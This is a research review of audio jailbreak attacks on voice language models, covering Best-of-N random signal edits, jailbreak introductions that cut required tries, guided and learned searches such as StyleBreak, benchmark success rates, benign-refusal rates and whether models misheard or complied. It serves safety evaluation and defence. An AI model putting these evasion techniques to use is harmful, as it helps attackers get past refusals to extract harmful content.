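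Attackers need far fewer tries when they combine random edits with a conventional jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues used another model to write a spoken introduction that weakens refusals, and placed it before each request. With this introduction, the attack needed 31 tries on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 24 on Gemini 1.5 Flash to match what random edits alone achieved in 6,000.

Much of that gain comes from the wording of the introduction. Without any edits, the best introduction succeeded with 76.7% of requests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a higher rate than 7,200 random edits achieved. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best introduction succeeded with only 34%, so the edits contributed more there.

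Rate limits slow an attacker down, as they slowed the researchers. But OpenAI staff gave the researchers access to the voice service and engineering support, and an attacker wouldn't get that help. So the results don't show how far an attacker with an ordinary account would get before the provider noticed.

Account monitoring could be a strong defence against this particular attack, because Best-of-N sends the same harmful words repeatedly and most tries end in a refusal. A provider that transcribed incoming speech and counted refusals per account could spot the attack long before the thousandth try, although one that needs only 24 tries would be much harder to spot. Hughes and colleagues also warned other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, before publishing, so providers have had time to prepare. None of this protects an open model such as DiVA, which an attacker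 can run privately.

### Tests on newer models

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* also contains the closest audio replication on newer models. In that test, 20 random signal edits raised the average success rate on ten open models from 7% to 22%. The 7% comes from a single try, so repetition alone may account for part of the rise.

Random editing is easy to carry out, but at least one audio attack succeeds more often. In tests by Peng and colleagues, AdvWave, an attack that optimizes the sound, had the highest success rate in their benchmark, at 96.2%.

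Typed tests provide better evidence on whether newer training stops Best-of-N. After 1,000 tries with random typos and capitals, GPT-4.1-mini, released in 2025, gave harmful answers to 89% or 93% of the HarmBench requests, depending on which of two automatic judges Feng and colleagues used. GPT-4o-mini, an older model of the same class, reached 85% in the original experiments. The two studies judged answers differently, so a gap of a few points is hard to interpret, but the newer model clearly wasn't much safer. The 2025 conference version of the paper by Hughes and colleagues adds o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, to the systems that the attack gets past.

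A developer could use the scaling law to test commercial voice models from 2025 and 2026 affordably. They could send each of 159 spoken requests 100 times with random edits, for a total of 15,900 recordings, and use the results to forecast the success rate for 1,000 tries. Repeating the test without edits would show how much of the risk comes from repetition.

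## Do the successful edits share a pattern that a guided search could find?

Successful signal edits share only a weak pattern. The random edits that Best-of-N finds rarely work on other requests, and they often fail when an attacker sends the same file again. Three attempts to build one edit that works on many requests also failed. Other studies report large gains from trying chosen combinations of edits or voices, but only one compared its choices with the same number of random ones. That study chose voices and wording instead of signal edits, and it found a clear gain on two of four models.

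### One edit for many requests

A universal edit, meaning one combination of speed, pitch, noise and so on that works on most requests, would save an attacker thousands of tries. Hughes and colleagues looked for one among the 480 random combinations they had tried on every request. No combination got harmful answers to more than five requests (about 3%) from either Gemini 1.5 Flash or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

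Even five successes for a single combination may be due to luck. The data that the team analysed afterwards contained 902 successes. Testing 480 combinations on 159 requests makes 76,320 attempts per model, so the average success rate was roughly 1% or less. At that rate, if all 480 combinations were equally good, the luckiest would still typically succeed on five or six requests.

The team also took the two best values of each edit from their tests of single edits and tried every combination of two to six edits. The best combination reached a success rate of 5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because these are the highest results from many combinations (716, if the team used the six edits in Best-of-N), they probably overstate how well the best combinations work. On requests the team had held back for testing, combining edits gave no significant gain over unedited recordings.

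If no setting is especially dangerous, a provider can't stop the attack by blocking a short list of settings.

### Sending a successful recording again

Hughes and colleagues also sent each successful recording to Gemini 1.5 Flash another 200 times. The recordings worked 15% of the time on average, but the median success rate was only about 2%. For the average to reach 15%, the better half must have worked at least 28% of the time on average. So a minority of the recordings were fairly dependable, and many of the rest had worked the first time by luck.

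They also changed the successful recordings slightly, in ways that a listener would barely notice or that don't alter the meaning. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the estimate from the previous section's 480 combinations.

| Recording | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Same file | 14.57% |
| Same edits applied afresh, sounds identical | 9.66% |
| "Please" and "thanks" added to the request | 2.45% |
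| Request sped up by 10% before the same edits | about 1.5% |
| Random combination of edits | roughly 1% or less |

The second row is possible because the software that changes the speed doesn't produce identical output every time. The new file sounds the same, but more than half of the numbers in its waveform are slightly different. Remaking the files, with no other change, lowered the success rate by a third. Part of that drop is expected because the team chose the original files for having worked, and the new copies weren't selected that way.

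The fresh copy still worked far more often than a random combination, so the settings carry some information about what works on that request. But a 10% change in speed removed nearly all of the advantage. A guided search usually improves on a good result by trying similar settings, and here similar settings worked hardly better than random ones. Hughes and colleagues also conclude that methods that improve an edit step by step may struggle to beat random tries.

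### Predicting success from the edit values

If successful edits shared a pattern, a classifier should be able to learn it. Hughes and colleagues collected 1,804 edited recordings, with equal numbers of successes and failures for each request. They gave two standard classifiers the six edit values and Whisper's encoding of the unedited recording, then trained them on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest.

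They measured the result by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect classifier would get 1.

The AUC was 0.65 with all the information included. It rose to 0.68 when the team left out the encoding of the unedited recording, and it was lowest when they left out all the edit values. Leaving out the encoding helped because the data set has as many failures as successes for each request, so knowing which request it is can't help, and the encoding mostly adds noise.

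An AUC of 0.68 is poor, but with about 540 test recordings it's too far above 0.5 to be luck. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width for successes and failures, an attacker who sent only the top-scoring tenth of random edits would succeed roughly 2.7 times as often per try. That would raise a 1% success rate to just under 3%. Some of that gain may come from the classifier learning to reject edits that make the speech impossible to understand, which an attacker could do by listening.

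Other checks turned up even less:

- The team found no link between the kind of edit that worked and the topic of the request.
- Whisper's encodings of successful and unsuccessful recordings didn't separate into two groups. The team had squeezed each encoding from hundreds of numbers down to three, though, and that could have hidden a difference.
- The successful edits did seem to form clusters. But the method they used, k-means, divides any data into as many clusters as the user asks for, so this is weak evidence.

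One result does suggest a shared pattern. The team had Gemini 1.5 Flash describe the recordings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarise the descriptions. In the summary, the successful recordings were more robotic and monotone, and the failed ones were more human and varied, but the paper gives no counts. According to the summary, the successful recordings also had "no background noise", although the attack adds noise, music and speech to all of them (sometimes too quietly to hear).

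The clearest pattern is in the requests, since the same ones tend to be hard to break on both Gemini models. Across the six kinds of voice tested, the correlation between the models ranged from 0.58 for human recordings to 1.00 for a laughing synthetic voice. A perfect correlation is suspicious in data this noisy, and may come from a handful of easy requests. Still, an attacker would learn more from the request than from how the recording was edited.

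### Two automated searches that failed

Before discovering Best-of-N, Hughes and colleagues tried to automate the search for a universal edit. Their first method was a greedy search. In each round it generated up to 50 random edits, tested each one in combination with the edits already chosen, and kept the edit with the highest attack success rate on 60 requests. Forty of these requests were text jailbreaks that other methods had already reworded, which gave the search more successes to work with.

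The success rate on those 60 requests rose moderately and levelled off after 12 rounds. On new requests it didn't rise, and in most versions of the experiment it ended below the rate for unedited recordings.

Luck can produce this result. Suppose all 50 candidates in a round have a true success rate of 20%. Each would succeed on 12 of the 60 requests on average, but the best of the 50 would typically succeed on about 19, or 32%. The search would record a 12-point gain and keep an edit that was no better than the others.

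Their second method, CMA-ES, is an evolutionary algorithm. It draws a group of edits from a bell-shaped distribution, tests them, and then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the edits that did best. To give it a clear signal, the team used borderline requests, which the model answered 40% to 60% of the time over repeated attempts. The success rate fluctuated but did not trend upward on any of three sets of requests.

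The drawback of borderline requests is that their results are also the most random. With 60 requests at a true rate of 50%, chance alone can shift the measured rate by 13 points in either direction. Hughes and colleagues call these results preliminary and suspect that the search would work better with access to the model's word probabilities. Those probabilities would show whether an edit had brought the model closer to complying even when it still refused, but commercial voice services don't always reveal them.

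### Thirty-two fixed combinations

Cheng and colleagues report much larger gains from combining edits. They took 262 explicit requests and made 32 versions of each by combining four voices or emotions with two settings each for emphasis, speed and background noise. They sent each version once and counted a request as successful if any of its 32 versions got a harmful answer.

The method tries the same 32 combinations of edits on every request and doesn't use the model's answers to choose the next one. Although the paper calls it query-based, it doesn't search for a pattern.

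The third column below shows the highest success rate that 32 tries with the plain recording could reach. It applies the formula for repeated tries with the plain success rate as p, and assumes that every request is equally hard.

| Model | Plain, one try | Ceiling for 32 plain tries | 32 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 48.1% | over 99% | 87.8% |
| SpeechGPT | 12.2% | 98% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 13.3% | 99% | 48.8% |
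| SALMONN-7B | 31.6% | over 99% | 85.1% |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.4% | 67% | 47.7% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 16.8% | over 99% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | 22% | 8.4% |

All seven results are below the ceiling, so repeating the plain recordings could in principle have produced any of them. Repetition probably doesn't explain all of the gain, because random edits beat it several times over in the Best-of-N experiments, and a model set to always pick the most likely word would answer a plain recording the same way every time. But Cheng and colleagues didn't send the plain recordings 32 times, so we can't tell how much the edits added.

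They also didn't try 32 random combinations, which would have shown whether their list was a good one. Their results for single edits suggest that it didn't have to be good to produce the increase they saw. The 20 single edits they tested on GPT-4o-Audio drew about 67 harmful answers to the explicit requests, or just over 3 each. At that rate, 32 tries would draw about 107. The combinations drew harmful answers to 22 requests, which takes only 22 harmful answers if each is to a different request. So the rise from 0.7% to 8.4% is possible even if combined edits are no stronger than single ones.

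The experiment gives another example of how misleading a single try can be. VITA-1.5 had one of the lowest attack success rates for plain recordings, but it complied with nearly half of the requests within 32 tries.

### A search that learns from the answers

The benchmark of Song and colleagues, AJailBench, does use a guided search. The method is Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to estimate where good results are likely and tries there next. It describes each edit by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for which of seven edits to switch on and one for how strong to make them. The search then runs as follows:

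1. Try 10 settings spread across the whole range.
2. Score each answer by how closely it resembles a typical refusal. Lower is better for the attacker.
3. Put the best 10% of settings in one group and the rest in another, and estimate how each group is distributed.
4. Generate 24 new candidates that resemble the good group, and try the one that most clearly belongs there and not in the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

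A separate check keeps the edits mild enough to preserve the meaning of the request.

This search has an advantage over the greedy and evolutionary ones because it scores answers by degree, so a hedged answer counts as progress over a flat refusal. But its early steps are close to guesswork, because after the first 10 tries the best 10% is a single setting. It also represents each set of edits with one number. Unless similar sets have similar numbers, a good result at 0.40 is little help in predicting the result at 0.41.

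The table compares the original recordings with the ones that the search selected. "No refusal phrase" is the paper's attack success rate, the share of answers that contain no refusal wording, such as an apology. Relevance is scored from 1 to 5. The model in the last row is labeled GPT-4o in the paper, but a smaller "mini" version is listed in the technical details.

| Model | No refusal phrase | Breaks content policy | Relevance | Similarity to refusals |
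|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 35.6% → 43.3% | 57.7% → 47.1% | 1.78 → 1.66 | 0.36 → 0.37 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1% → 52.6% | 66.4% → 53.7% | 3.14 → 2.73 | 0.35 → 0.34 |
| DiVA | 58.0% → 67.4% | 58.0% → 50.3% | 2.74 → 2.61 | 0.34 → 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1% → 73.7% | 77.3% → 75.3% | 3.27 → 2.88 | 0.31 → 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% → 31.4% | 35.0% → 24.9% | 2.80 → 2.63 | 0.55 → 0.55 |

All five models used refusal phrases less often after the search. But their answers also became less relevant, and fewer of them broke the content policy. Song and colleagues conclude that the edits make the models less safe on most measures. A more cautious reading is that the search found what it was told to look for, answers that don't sound like refusals, and that some of these were vague or off topic. Even by that standard the change was small. Similarity to refusals hardly moved in three of the five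 models. (The paper measures it differently here from how the search did.)

The fall in policy violations may be partly an artefact, because the rates before and after the search may come from different sets of recordings. In this comparison, the policy violation rates for the original recordings are identical to those in the paper's main results, but the starting values for every other measure differ from the main results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gives the strongest evidence of a real effect, since the average harmfulness of its answers also rose, from 3.08 to 3.43 on a five-point scale. In the other four models, harmfulness changed by about 0.1 or less.

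This test is fairer in one respect than counting any success in 32 tries. Song and colleagues ran the selected recordings five times and averaged the results, so a lucky answer during the search doesn't count as a success by itself.

The paper doesn't compare its search with random search. Picking the best of several random edits would also beat the unedited recording, and the paper doesn't state how many tries the search used in total. The comparison would take almost no extra work, because the first 10 tries don't depend on earlier answers. Someone could take the best of those 10 for each request and check how much the later, guided tries improved on it.

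The edits that the search chose don't suggest a strong pattern either. The paper singles out tempo changes and fades at the start and end as the most common choices, but each of the seven edits made up roughly 12% to 16% of the selection, close to the 14% that an even split would give.

### Choosing a voice for each request

StyleBreak, the attack from Li and colleagues, has the control that the other studies lack. It chooses among 70 speaking styles, each combining one of seven emotions, five age groups and two sexes. A small neural network, called a policy network, assigns a probability to each emotion, age group and sex based on the request. The team trained the network on 200 requests, giving higher rewards to styles that got more harmful answers, so it learned to make those styles more likely. They then tested it on 50 new requests.

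A preliminary test gave them a reason to choose a style for each request separately. They tried 20 styles on six requests with Qwen2-Audio, and the most successful style varied by request. That could also happen by chance. If they repeated each test five times, as they did elsewhere, every success rate would be a multiple of 20%, and the best of the 20 styles would often have scored highest by luck.

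The main comparison is more convincing. Both versions of the attack below rewrite the request in emotional language, read it in a matching voice and allow three tries. One version picks the style at random, and the other uses the trained network to pick it.

| Model | Plain recording | Random style | Trained network | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.0% | 17.2% | 30.5% | 13.3 points |
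| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.0% | 9.6% | 22.2% | 12.6 points |
| MERaLiON | 4.0% | 35.1% | 37.8% | 2.7 points |
| Ultravox | 4.0% | 14.8% | 16.9% | 2.1 points |

The network did much better than random choice on two models and only slightly better on the other two. The gain is probably real, because all four differences go in the same direction, but its size is uncertain. With only 50 requests, even a 13-point gap would be within the margin of error for two separate samples, although using the same requests for both versions makes the comparison more precise.

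It's less clear what the network learned. It may match the style to the request, as intended, or it may have found a few styles that work well on everything. Comparing it on new requests with the single style that did best in training would show which. The choice of emotion also determines how the attack rewrites the request, so some of the gain may come from better wording rather than the voice. On MERaLiON, for example, requests rewritten to sound surprised succeeded 8.6 points more often than those in the next-best emotion.

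Li and colleagues also tried sending the unmodified recordings up to ten times, which barely raised the success rate, while the full attack gained 30.5 points over the same number of tries. This makes it more likely that the edits contributed to the 32-combination result on Qwen2-Audio, a model both studies tested.

The network's choices may carry over to other models. The team trained it on Qwen2-Audio and used it unchanged on GPT-4o, where the full attack raised the success rates of four existing attacks by 2.1 to 9.5 percentage points. But with about 50 requests, that is one to five more successes. The test also did not include a version with randomly chosen styles, so the rewriting alone could account for the gain.

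StyleBreak's success is consistent with the failed searches on Gemini. Hughes and colleagues looked for a single edit that would work on every request, while Li and colleagues allowed a different choice for each request and could also change the wording. Li and colleagues also had only 70 options, so a good choice didn't depend on finding a narrow range of speeds or pitches. For signal edits, it would be informative to search separately for each request and compare the results with those from an equal number of random tries, but none of these four studies did this.

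## How do newer models compare when tested in the same way?

Newer open models differ widely. In the broadest recent test, one model gave harmful answers to 62% of requests within 20 tries with signal edits, and another to 1%. Changing the voice had a larger effect on average, but most of the altered voices also spoke a different language, so accent and tone can't explain the whole rise. Much less is public about commercial models. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for its voice models mentions tests with altered audio but doesn't report the results.

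### Ten open models and 100 requests

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, from May 2026, puts ten open models from 2025 and 2026 through the same tests. The team had a synthesizer read the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench in a neutral, middle-aged male voice, and the models received them only as sound. The team then made two sets of 20 recordings for each request:

- **Signal edits.** The first recording is the plain one. The other 19 combine random settings for nine kinds of edit, such as tempo, pitch, filtering, noise, echo and compression. Each kind has a "no change" setting, but if all settings were equally likely, a typical recording would have seven or eight edits at once.
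- **Changed voices.** The first recording is again the plain one. For the other 19, the synthesizer reads the request in randomly chosen voices.

The team remade recordings that Whisper transcribed badly. An attack succeeded if gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open safety classifier from OpenAI, judged the answer to any of the 20 recordings harmful. The classifier agreed well with human reviewers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

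For comparison, the table includes an attack that had only one try, a rewrite that asks the model to play a character who would carry out the request. The last column gives the benign refusal rate, which is the share of 100 harmless requests in the plain voice that the model refused.

| Model | Plain voice | 20 signal edits | 20 changed voices | Role-play rewrite | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
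| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 62% | 55% | 5% | 6% |
| Voxtral Small (24B) | 19% | 40% | 66% | 86% | 1% |
| MiDashengLM-7B | 13% | 37% | 60% | 52% | 5% |
| MOSS-Audio-8B | 7% | 34% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| Voxtral Mini (3B) | 6% | 24% | 53% | 75% | 10% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2% | 13% | 53% | 20% | 24% |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 1% | 6% | 12% | 9% | 56% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1% | 3% | 32% | 12% | 18% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat-8B | 0% | 3% | 44% | 37% | 14% |
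| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0% | 1% | 24% | 45% | 25% |
| **Average** | 7.1% | 22.3% | 45.8% | 37.6% | 17.1% |

Each plain recording was tried only once, but the lack of repeat tries wouldn't explain most of the difference. The models always chose the most likely next word (greedy decoding), so the same recording should get the same answer every time.

Results still varied slightly between runs. When the team put a guard model in front of the ten models, a few success rates rose by one or two points, even though the guard could only block requests. The rise from 0% to 1% on Qwen3-Omni is therefore too small to mean anything, but the 40-point rise on Audio Flamingo 3 is clearly real.

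### Signal edits work best on models that already comply

Five of the ten models in the table complied with at least 6% of plain requests. Signal edits raised their average compliance from 13.4% to 39.4%, which accounts for 86% of the total rise across all ten models. For the other five, the average rose from 0.8% to 5.2%. Random edits seem to have little effect unless a model's refusals are already weak.

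The same two groups differ in how they treat harmless requests. Each of the five resistant models refused at least 14% of them, and none of the other five refused more than 12%. So some of the resistance may come from general caution and not from a better understanding of altered speech. MOSS-Audio-4B is the extreme case, since it refused more than half of the harmless requests. (These requests touch on the same themes as the harmful ones, such as a short story about a drug user, so the models would probably refuse fewer everyday questions.)

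Larger or newer models are not necessarily safer. In both families with two sizes, the larger model gave more harmful answers after signal edits. The MOSS-Audio models, among the newest tested, ended up with harmful-answer rates of 6% and 34%. With only 100 requests, though, a gap of less than about 13 points between two models with rates near 30% could be due to chance.

Signal edits worked better on Audio Flamingo 3 than on any other model, but the role-play rewrite lowered the attack success rate on it from 22% to 5%. On the other nine models, the single role-play attempt succeeded more often than all 20 signal edits. The role-play recordings averaged about 25 seconds, compared with 6 for the plain ones, and Audio Flamingo 3 may handle long spoken instructions badly.

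### Changed voices or changed languages?

Changed voices worked well on models that signal edits barely affected. Fun-Audio-Chat went from 0% to 44%, and Phi-4-Multimodal from 2% to 53%. The paper concludes that saying the same request in a different way can substantially change a model's safety.

Most of these recordings didn't use the same words, however, because 1,717 of the 2,000 were in a language other than English. Another 100 used the plain English voice that begins each set. The synthesizer worked from a written description that set the voice's language, accent, emotion, age, sex and pace. There were ten possible languages, and the team translated the requests with Google's translation service.

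That leaves 183 altered English recordings, or fewer than two per request. If they were drawn at random, about one request in seven would have no altered English version. The accent settings apply mostly to other languages, so a "strong non-native accent" could mean accented Korean or Russian.

JALMBench, a benchmark from Peng and colleagues, can help judge how much language matters because it varies accent and language separately across 12 mostly older models. On average, requests succeeded 22.1% of the time in both US and British accents, 23.8% in an Australian accent and 24.5% in an Indian one. Recordings by six volunteers, two each from China, India and the United States, averaged 21.5%.

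Translation had a bigger effect, which differed between models. The average success rate fell in all nine other languages, to between 6.5% and 18.9%. But four models (Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash) complied with fewer than 8% of the English requests, and translated requests succeeded more often than English ones in 23 of the 36 combinations of these models and the nine languages. Qwen2-Audio, for example, complied with 7.3% of the requests in English and 27.2% in Portuguese. For the other eight models, translation raised the success rate in only 6 of 72 combinations.

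One explanation is that models with weak refusals answer nearly anything they understand, so they mainly give fewer useful answers in a language they know less well. A model with strong refusals in English may answer more harmful requests in another language if its refusal training doesn't cover that language as well. The choice of groups exaggerates the contrast somewhat, since a model with an unusually low English score will tend to look worse in other languages, but chance alone wouldn't produce a 20-point rise on 246 requests.

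The resistant half of the ten models tested fits this pattern. Translation probably explains much of the rise among these models, although the exact share can't be determined from the published averages. Accent and emotion could also contribute, especially when combined with another language.

The paper also charts which languages, accents and emotions appear in the successful recordings. The team calls these charts descriptive, not causal, since a setting can be common among the successes just because the team used it often. The charts also pool results from defended and undefended models. Rerunning the test with 20 altered voices in English, or counting how often the existing 183 recordings succeeded, would show whether a setting made success more likely or was just used more often.

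The judge is another reason for caution about the 45.8% average. The team compared the judge's decisions with those of human reviewers on 20 answers from each combination of attack and defence. For changed voices tested on undefended models, that would be only about two answers per language.

### What the extra tries cost

Twenty tries take much longer than one. The paper measures the time from preparing the speech to judging the answers. Dividing that time by the success rate gives roughly how much time each successful request takes.

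| Attack | Time per request | Success rate | Time per successful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voice | 3.3 seconds | 7.1% | 47 seconds |
| Role-play rewrite | 11.9 seconds | 37.6% | 32 seconds |
| 20 signal edits | 58.5 seconds | 22.3% | 262 seconds |
| 20 changed voices | 74.8 seconds | 45.8% | 163 seconds |

By this measure, signal edits are the least efficient of the four attacks. Plain requests look more efficient, but 93% of them failed, which matters because an attacker usually wants the answer to one particular question.

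The exact times depend on the team's hardware, so the ratios are more informative. They support the paper's view that the role-play rewrite is the more practical threat and that the voice test is closer to a worst case.

### Eighteen single edits against 600 random combinations

JALMBench also compares two audio attacks on the same requests. One tries 18 versions of a recording, each with a single change, and the other, Best-of-N, tries 600 random combinations of changes. The high success rates for single changes suggest that a request counted as a success if any of the 18 versions worked. The benchmark used greedy decoding, which removes random sampling, although a commercial service may still vary its answers.

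| Model | Plain voice | 18 single edits | 600 random combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3% | 5.7% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7% | 9.3% | 97.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3% | 34.1% | 85.4% |
| DiVA | 7.7% | 11.8% | 85.3% |
| Freeze-Omni | 13.0% | 32.1% | 89.8% |
| VITA-1.5 | 14.6% | 58.1% | 90.2% |
| SpeechGPT | 20.7% | 69.5% | 81.3% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 26.4% | 61.0% | 89.0% |
| Spirit LM | 27.2% | 91.1% | 91.5% |
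| SALMONN-13B | 38.6% | 92.3% | 98.8% |
| VITA-1.0 | 41.5% | 87.8% | 92.3% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| **Average** | 22.1% | 54.2% | 88.9% |

(One summary table in the paper attaches these averages to the wrong attacks. The rates for individual models confirm the assignment used here.)

With one try, the twelve models complied with 3% to 59% of requests. With 600 tries, eleven of them complied with more than 80%, including some that had resisted single edits well. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, had the second-lowest rate on single edits (9.3%), after GPT-4o-Audio, but complied with 97.6% of requests within 600 tries.

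The comparison doesn't show whether combining edits is better than using them one at a time, because Best-of-N also had 33 times as many tries as the single-edit attack. Requests that succeeded under Best-of-N needed about 58 tries on average, three times as many as the single-edit attack allowed.

Some of the 600-try successes may also be judging errors. Peng and colleagues had people check 180 answers and found three that the judge, GPT-4o, had wrongly marked as harmful. That is a good result for a one-try test. But if the judge wrongly flagged just one answer in 1,000, a model that never complied would appear to fail on 45% of requests after 600 tries at each. A sample of 180 is too small to rule out such an error rate.

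AdvWave's 96.2% success rate in the same benchmark comes from a version in which GPT-4o rewrites the request for up to 30 rounds and a synthesizer reads the result aloud, so it is not evidence about altered sound. A different version of AdvWave, which optimizes the audio, averaged 81.2% on the three models that the team tried.

Peng and colleagues found that attacks that succeeded more than 60% of the time usually took at least 100 seconds per request, and they call such attacks impractical. That seems too optimistic, because a delay of a few minutes would matter in a live conversation but not to someone sending recordings through a developer account.

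The two benchmarks share no models, so they give only a rough idea of progress. The closest comparison is between two generations from the Qwen team. Qwen2-Audio went from 7.3% to 34.1% with 18 single edits, while Qwen3-Omni went from 0% to 1% with 20 combined ones. The requests, edits and judges differed, but a gap that large suggests the newer model resists this kind of attack better.

### Commercial voice models

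The ten-model comparison includes no commercial systems, and the two in JALMBench are old by now. Qian and Li's July 2026 study also used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash as its commercial targets. Their attack with altered voices succeeded on 21.2% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash. No whole number of successes out of their 95 requests gives that percentage, so the total may have been different. Savoldi and colleagues tested newer systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-realtime-2, but only with natural, unedited recordings of native and non-native speakers.

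The developers' own documents fill little of this gap. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares two models that can listen and speak at the same time, GPT-Live-1 and a smaller "mini" version, with the models behind the older Advanced Voice Mode. On requests for help with illicit behaviour, GPT-Live-1 raised the safety score (higher is safer) from 0.74 to 0.97 for prompts taken from real users' recordings, and from 0.63 to 0.97 for synthetic speech. The mini version improved by a similar amount.

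These gains are probably real, but the first comparison favours the new models because OpenAI built it around cases that the older models handled badly. If two models each fail on 10% of prompts, but on different ones, the first would score 0 on a test made only of its own failures and the second would get a perfect score, although the two are equally safe overall. It's also unclear how much the test depends on sound, because the card describes transcribing the users' audio before generating the model's response.

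None of these scores measures resistance to altered speech. Among the ten open models, five had attack success rates of 2% or less on unedited speech, but their rates ranged from 1% to 13% after 20 signal edits, so a good score on ordinary speech doesn't show whether a model resists altered speech.

OpenAI's testers examined "audio-specific perturbations" and other risks, such as impersonation and scams, in models without the surrounding safety filters. They began before any safety training and ran two more rounds as the safeguards improved. The card reports that the later rounds confirmed the fixes, but it doesn't describe the perturbations or give the number of attempts or the success rate.

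GPT-Live also has protections beyond the voice model itself. The deployed system checks speech and answers during the conversation and can interrupt or end a call. It also passes complex work to other OpenAI models, which have their own safety training. The results for open models, which had no such protection, therefore can't be applied to GPT-Live.

Google publishes less about safety in speech. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) gives scores on three tests of audio ability, including 95.9% on a test of spoken reasoning. It lists the kinds of safety evaluation the company carried out, but includes no results and nothing about altered speech. For risks and safeguards, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, which Flash Live is based on. The automated safety results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* cover typed requests, images and requests in several languages.

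Google has released newer voice models since then. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists a card for Gemini 3.8 Audio, updated on September 24, 2026, which readers can check for more recent figures.

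## Has the model complied, or has it misheard the request?

In most studies, it is unclear whether the model complied or misheard, because the attack success rate counts harmful answers without recording what the model heard. Mishearing can hide a real jailbreak or create a false one. The best evidence that models understood the edited requests comes from the recent comparison of ten open models, where a speech recogniser transcribed about 98% of the words correctly in a sample of the edited recordings. It is still unclear whether models understand requests with harsher edits, such as heavy reverberation.

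### Four outcomes

A spoken request can end in one of four ways:

1. The model understands the request and refuses.
2. The model understands the request and answers it.
3. The model mishears the request and responds harmlessly. (This includes refusing something it couldn't make out.)
4. The model mishears the request, and the judge still flags the answer as harmful.

Only the second outcome is clearly a jailbreak. The third lowers the attack success rate just as a refusal would, so an edit that ruins the recording can make the model look safer. This probably explains why success fell to nearly zero when Hughes and colleagues played speech at more than three times normal speed, and it may explain why SpeechGPT complied less when Cheng and colleagues raised the pitch.

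The fourth outcome raises the rate, and it covers two situations. The model might mishear the request as a different harmful one and answer that, which is a real safety failure even though the attacker didn't get the answer they wanted. Or the model might give a long, confused answer that the judge mistakes for help, which isn't a safety failure.

If u is the share of requests that the model understands, c is the share of those that it answers, and f is the share of misheard requests that the judge flags, then

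attack success rate = u × c + (1 − u) × f

An edit can change all three numbers, but most papers report only the total.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 harmful requests. With clean audio, the model understands 90 and answers 9 of them. The table compares this with three hypothetical edits to the audio. After each edit, the model understands only 60 requests.

| Recording | Understood and refused | Understood and answered | Misheard, harmless | Misheard, flagged | Attack success rate | Compliance among understood requests |
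|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 9% | 10% |
| Edit A | 51 | 9 | 40 | 0 | 9% | 15% |
| Edit B | 54 | 6 | 32 | 8 | 14% | 10% |
| Edit C | 54 | 6 | 40 | 0 | 6% | 10% |

With edit A, the model answers 15% of the requests it understands, up from 10%, but the overall rate stays at 9%, which makes the edit seem to have no effect. Edits B and C don't change the share of understood requests that the model answers, although B looks like a successful attack and C looks like a protection.

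Even the 15% may not show that Edit A made the model more compliant. The edit makes the model mishear 30 requests that it used to understand. If it had refused all 30, the 9 it answers now may be the same 9 as before. In that case the edit changed no decisions, and the percentage rose only because the refused requests dropped out of the count. This could happen if requests with unusual technical words are both harder to hear and more likely to be refused.

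A fairer comparison uses only the 60 requests that the model understood in both versions. If the model answered 6 of them in the clean version and 9 in the edited version, the edit may have weakened its refusals.

### Word error rate

To estimate how many requests a model could have understood, researchers often measure a speech recogniser's word error rate on the edited recordings.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* used Whisper-large-v3 to transcribe the recordings and set a word error rate limit of 0.25 for English. If any edited version of a request exceeded the limit, the plain recording was remade and edited again. The harmful requests averaged 14 words, so the limit allows about three mistakes in a typical request.

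The recordings were much clearer than the limit required. In a sample of 160 edited files (20 requests with 8 sets of edits each), the mean word error rate was 0.019, or about one mistake in every four requests, and 95% of the files had a rate of 0.1 or lower. Mishearing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise in the average attack success rate from 7% to 22%, at least for models that recognize speech about as well as Whisper.

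A low word error rate doesn't guarantee that a transcript preserves the meaning, because every mistake counts equally. If "Remind me not to take the blue pills tonight" is transcribed with "those" instead of "the", one of the nine words is wrong, which gives a rate of 0.11. Leaving out "not" gives the same rate but reverses the meaning.

A few very bad transcripts can also distort the average, and may have done so for the reverberated accents. When the ten-model team checked 40 Italian recordings for their test of changed voices, 36 were within the Italian limit of 0.30, but the mean was 0.292.

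### Whisper doesn't hear what another model hears

A Whisper transcript is indirect evidence of what another model understood. Whisper predicts likely words from context, so it can fill in a word that is barely audible. It can also fail on recordings that another model partly understands. For example, Whisper got most words wrong in accented speech with heavy reverberation, but the tested models still gave many harmful answers.

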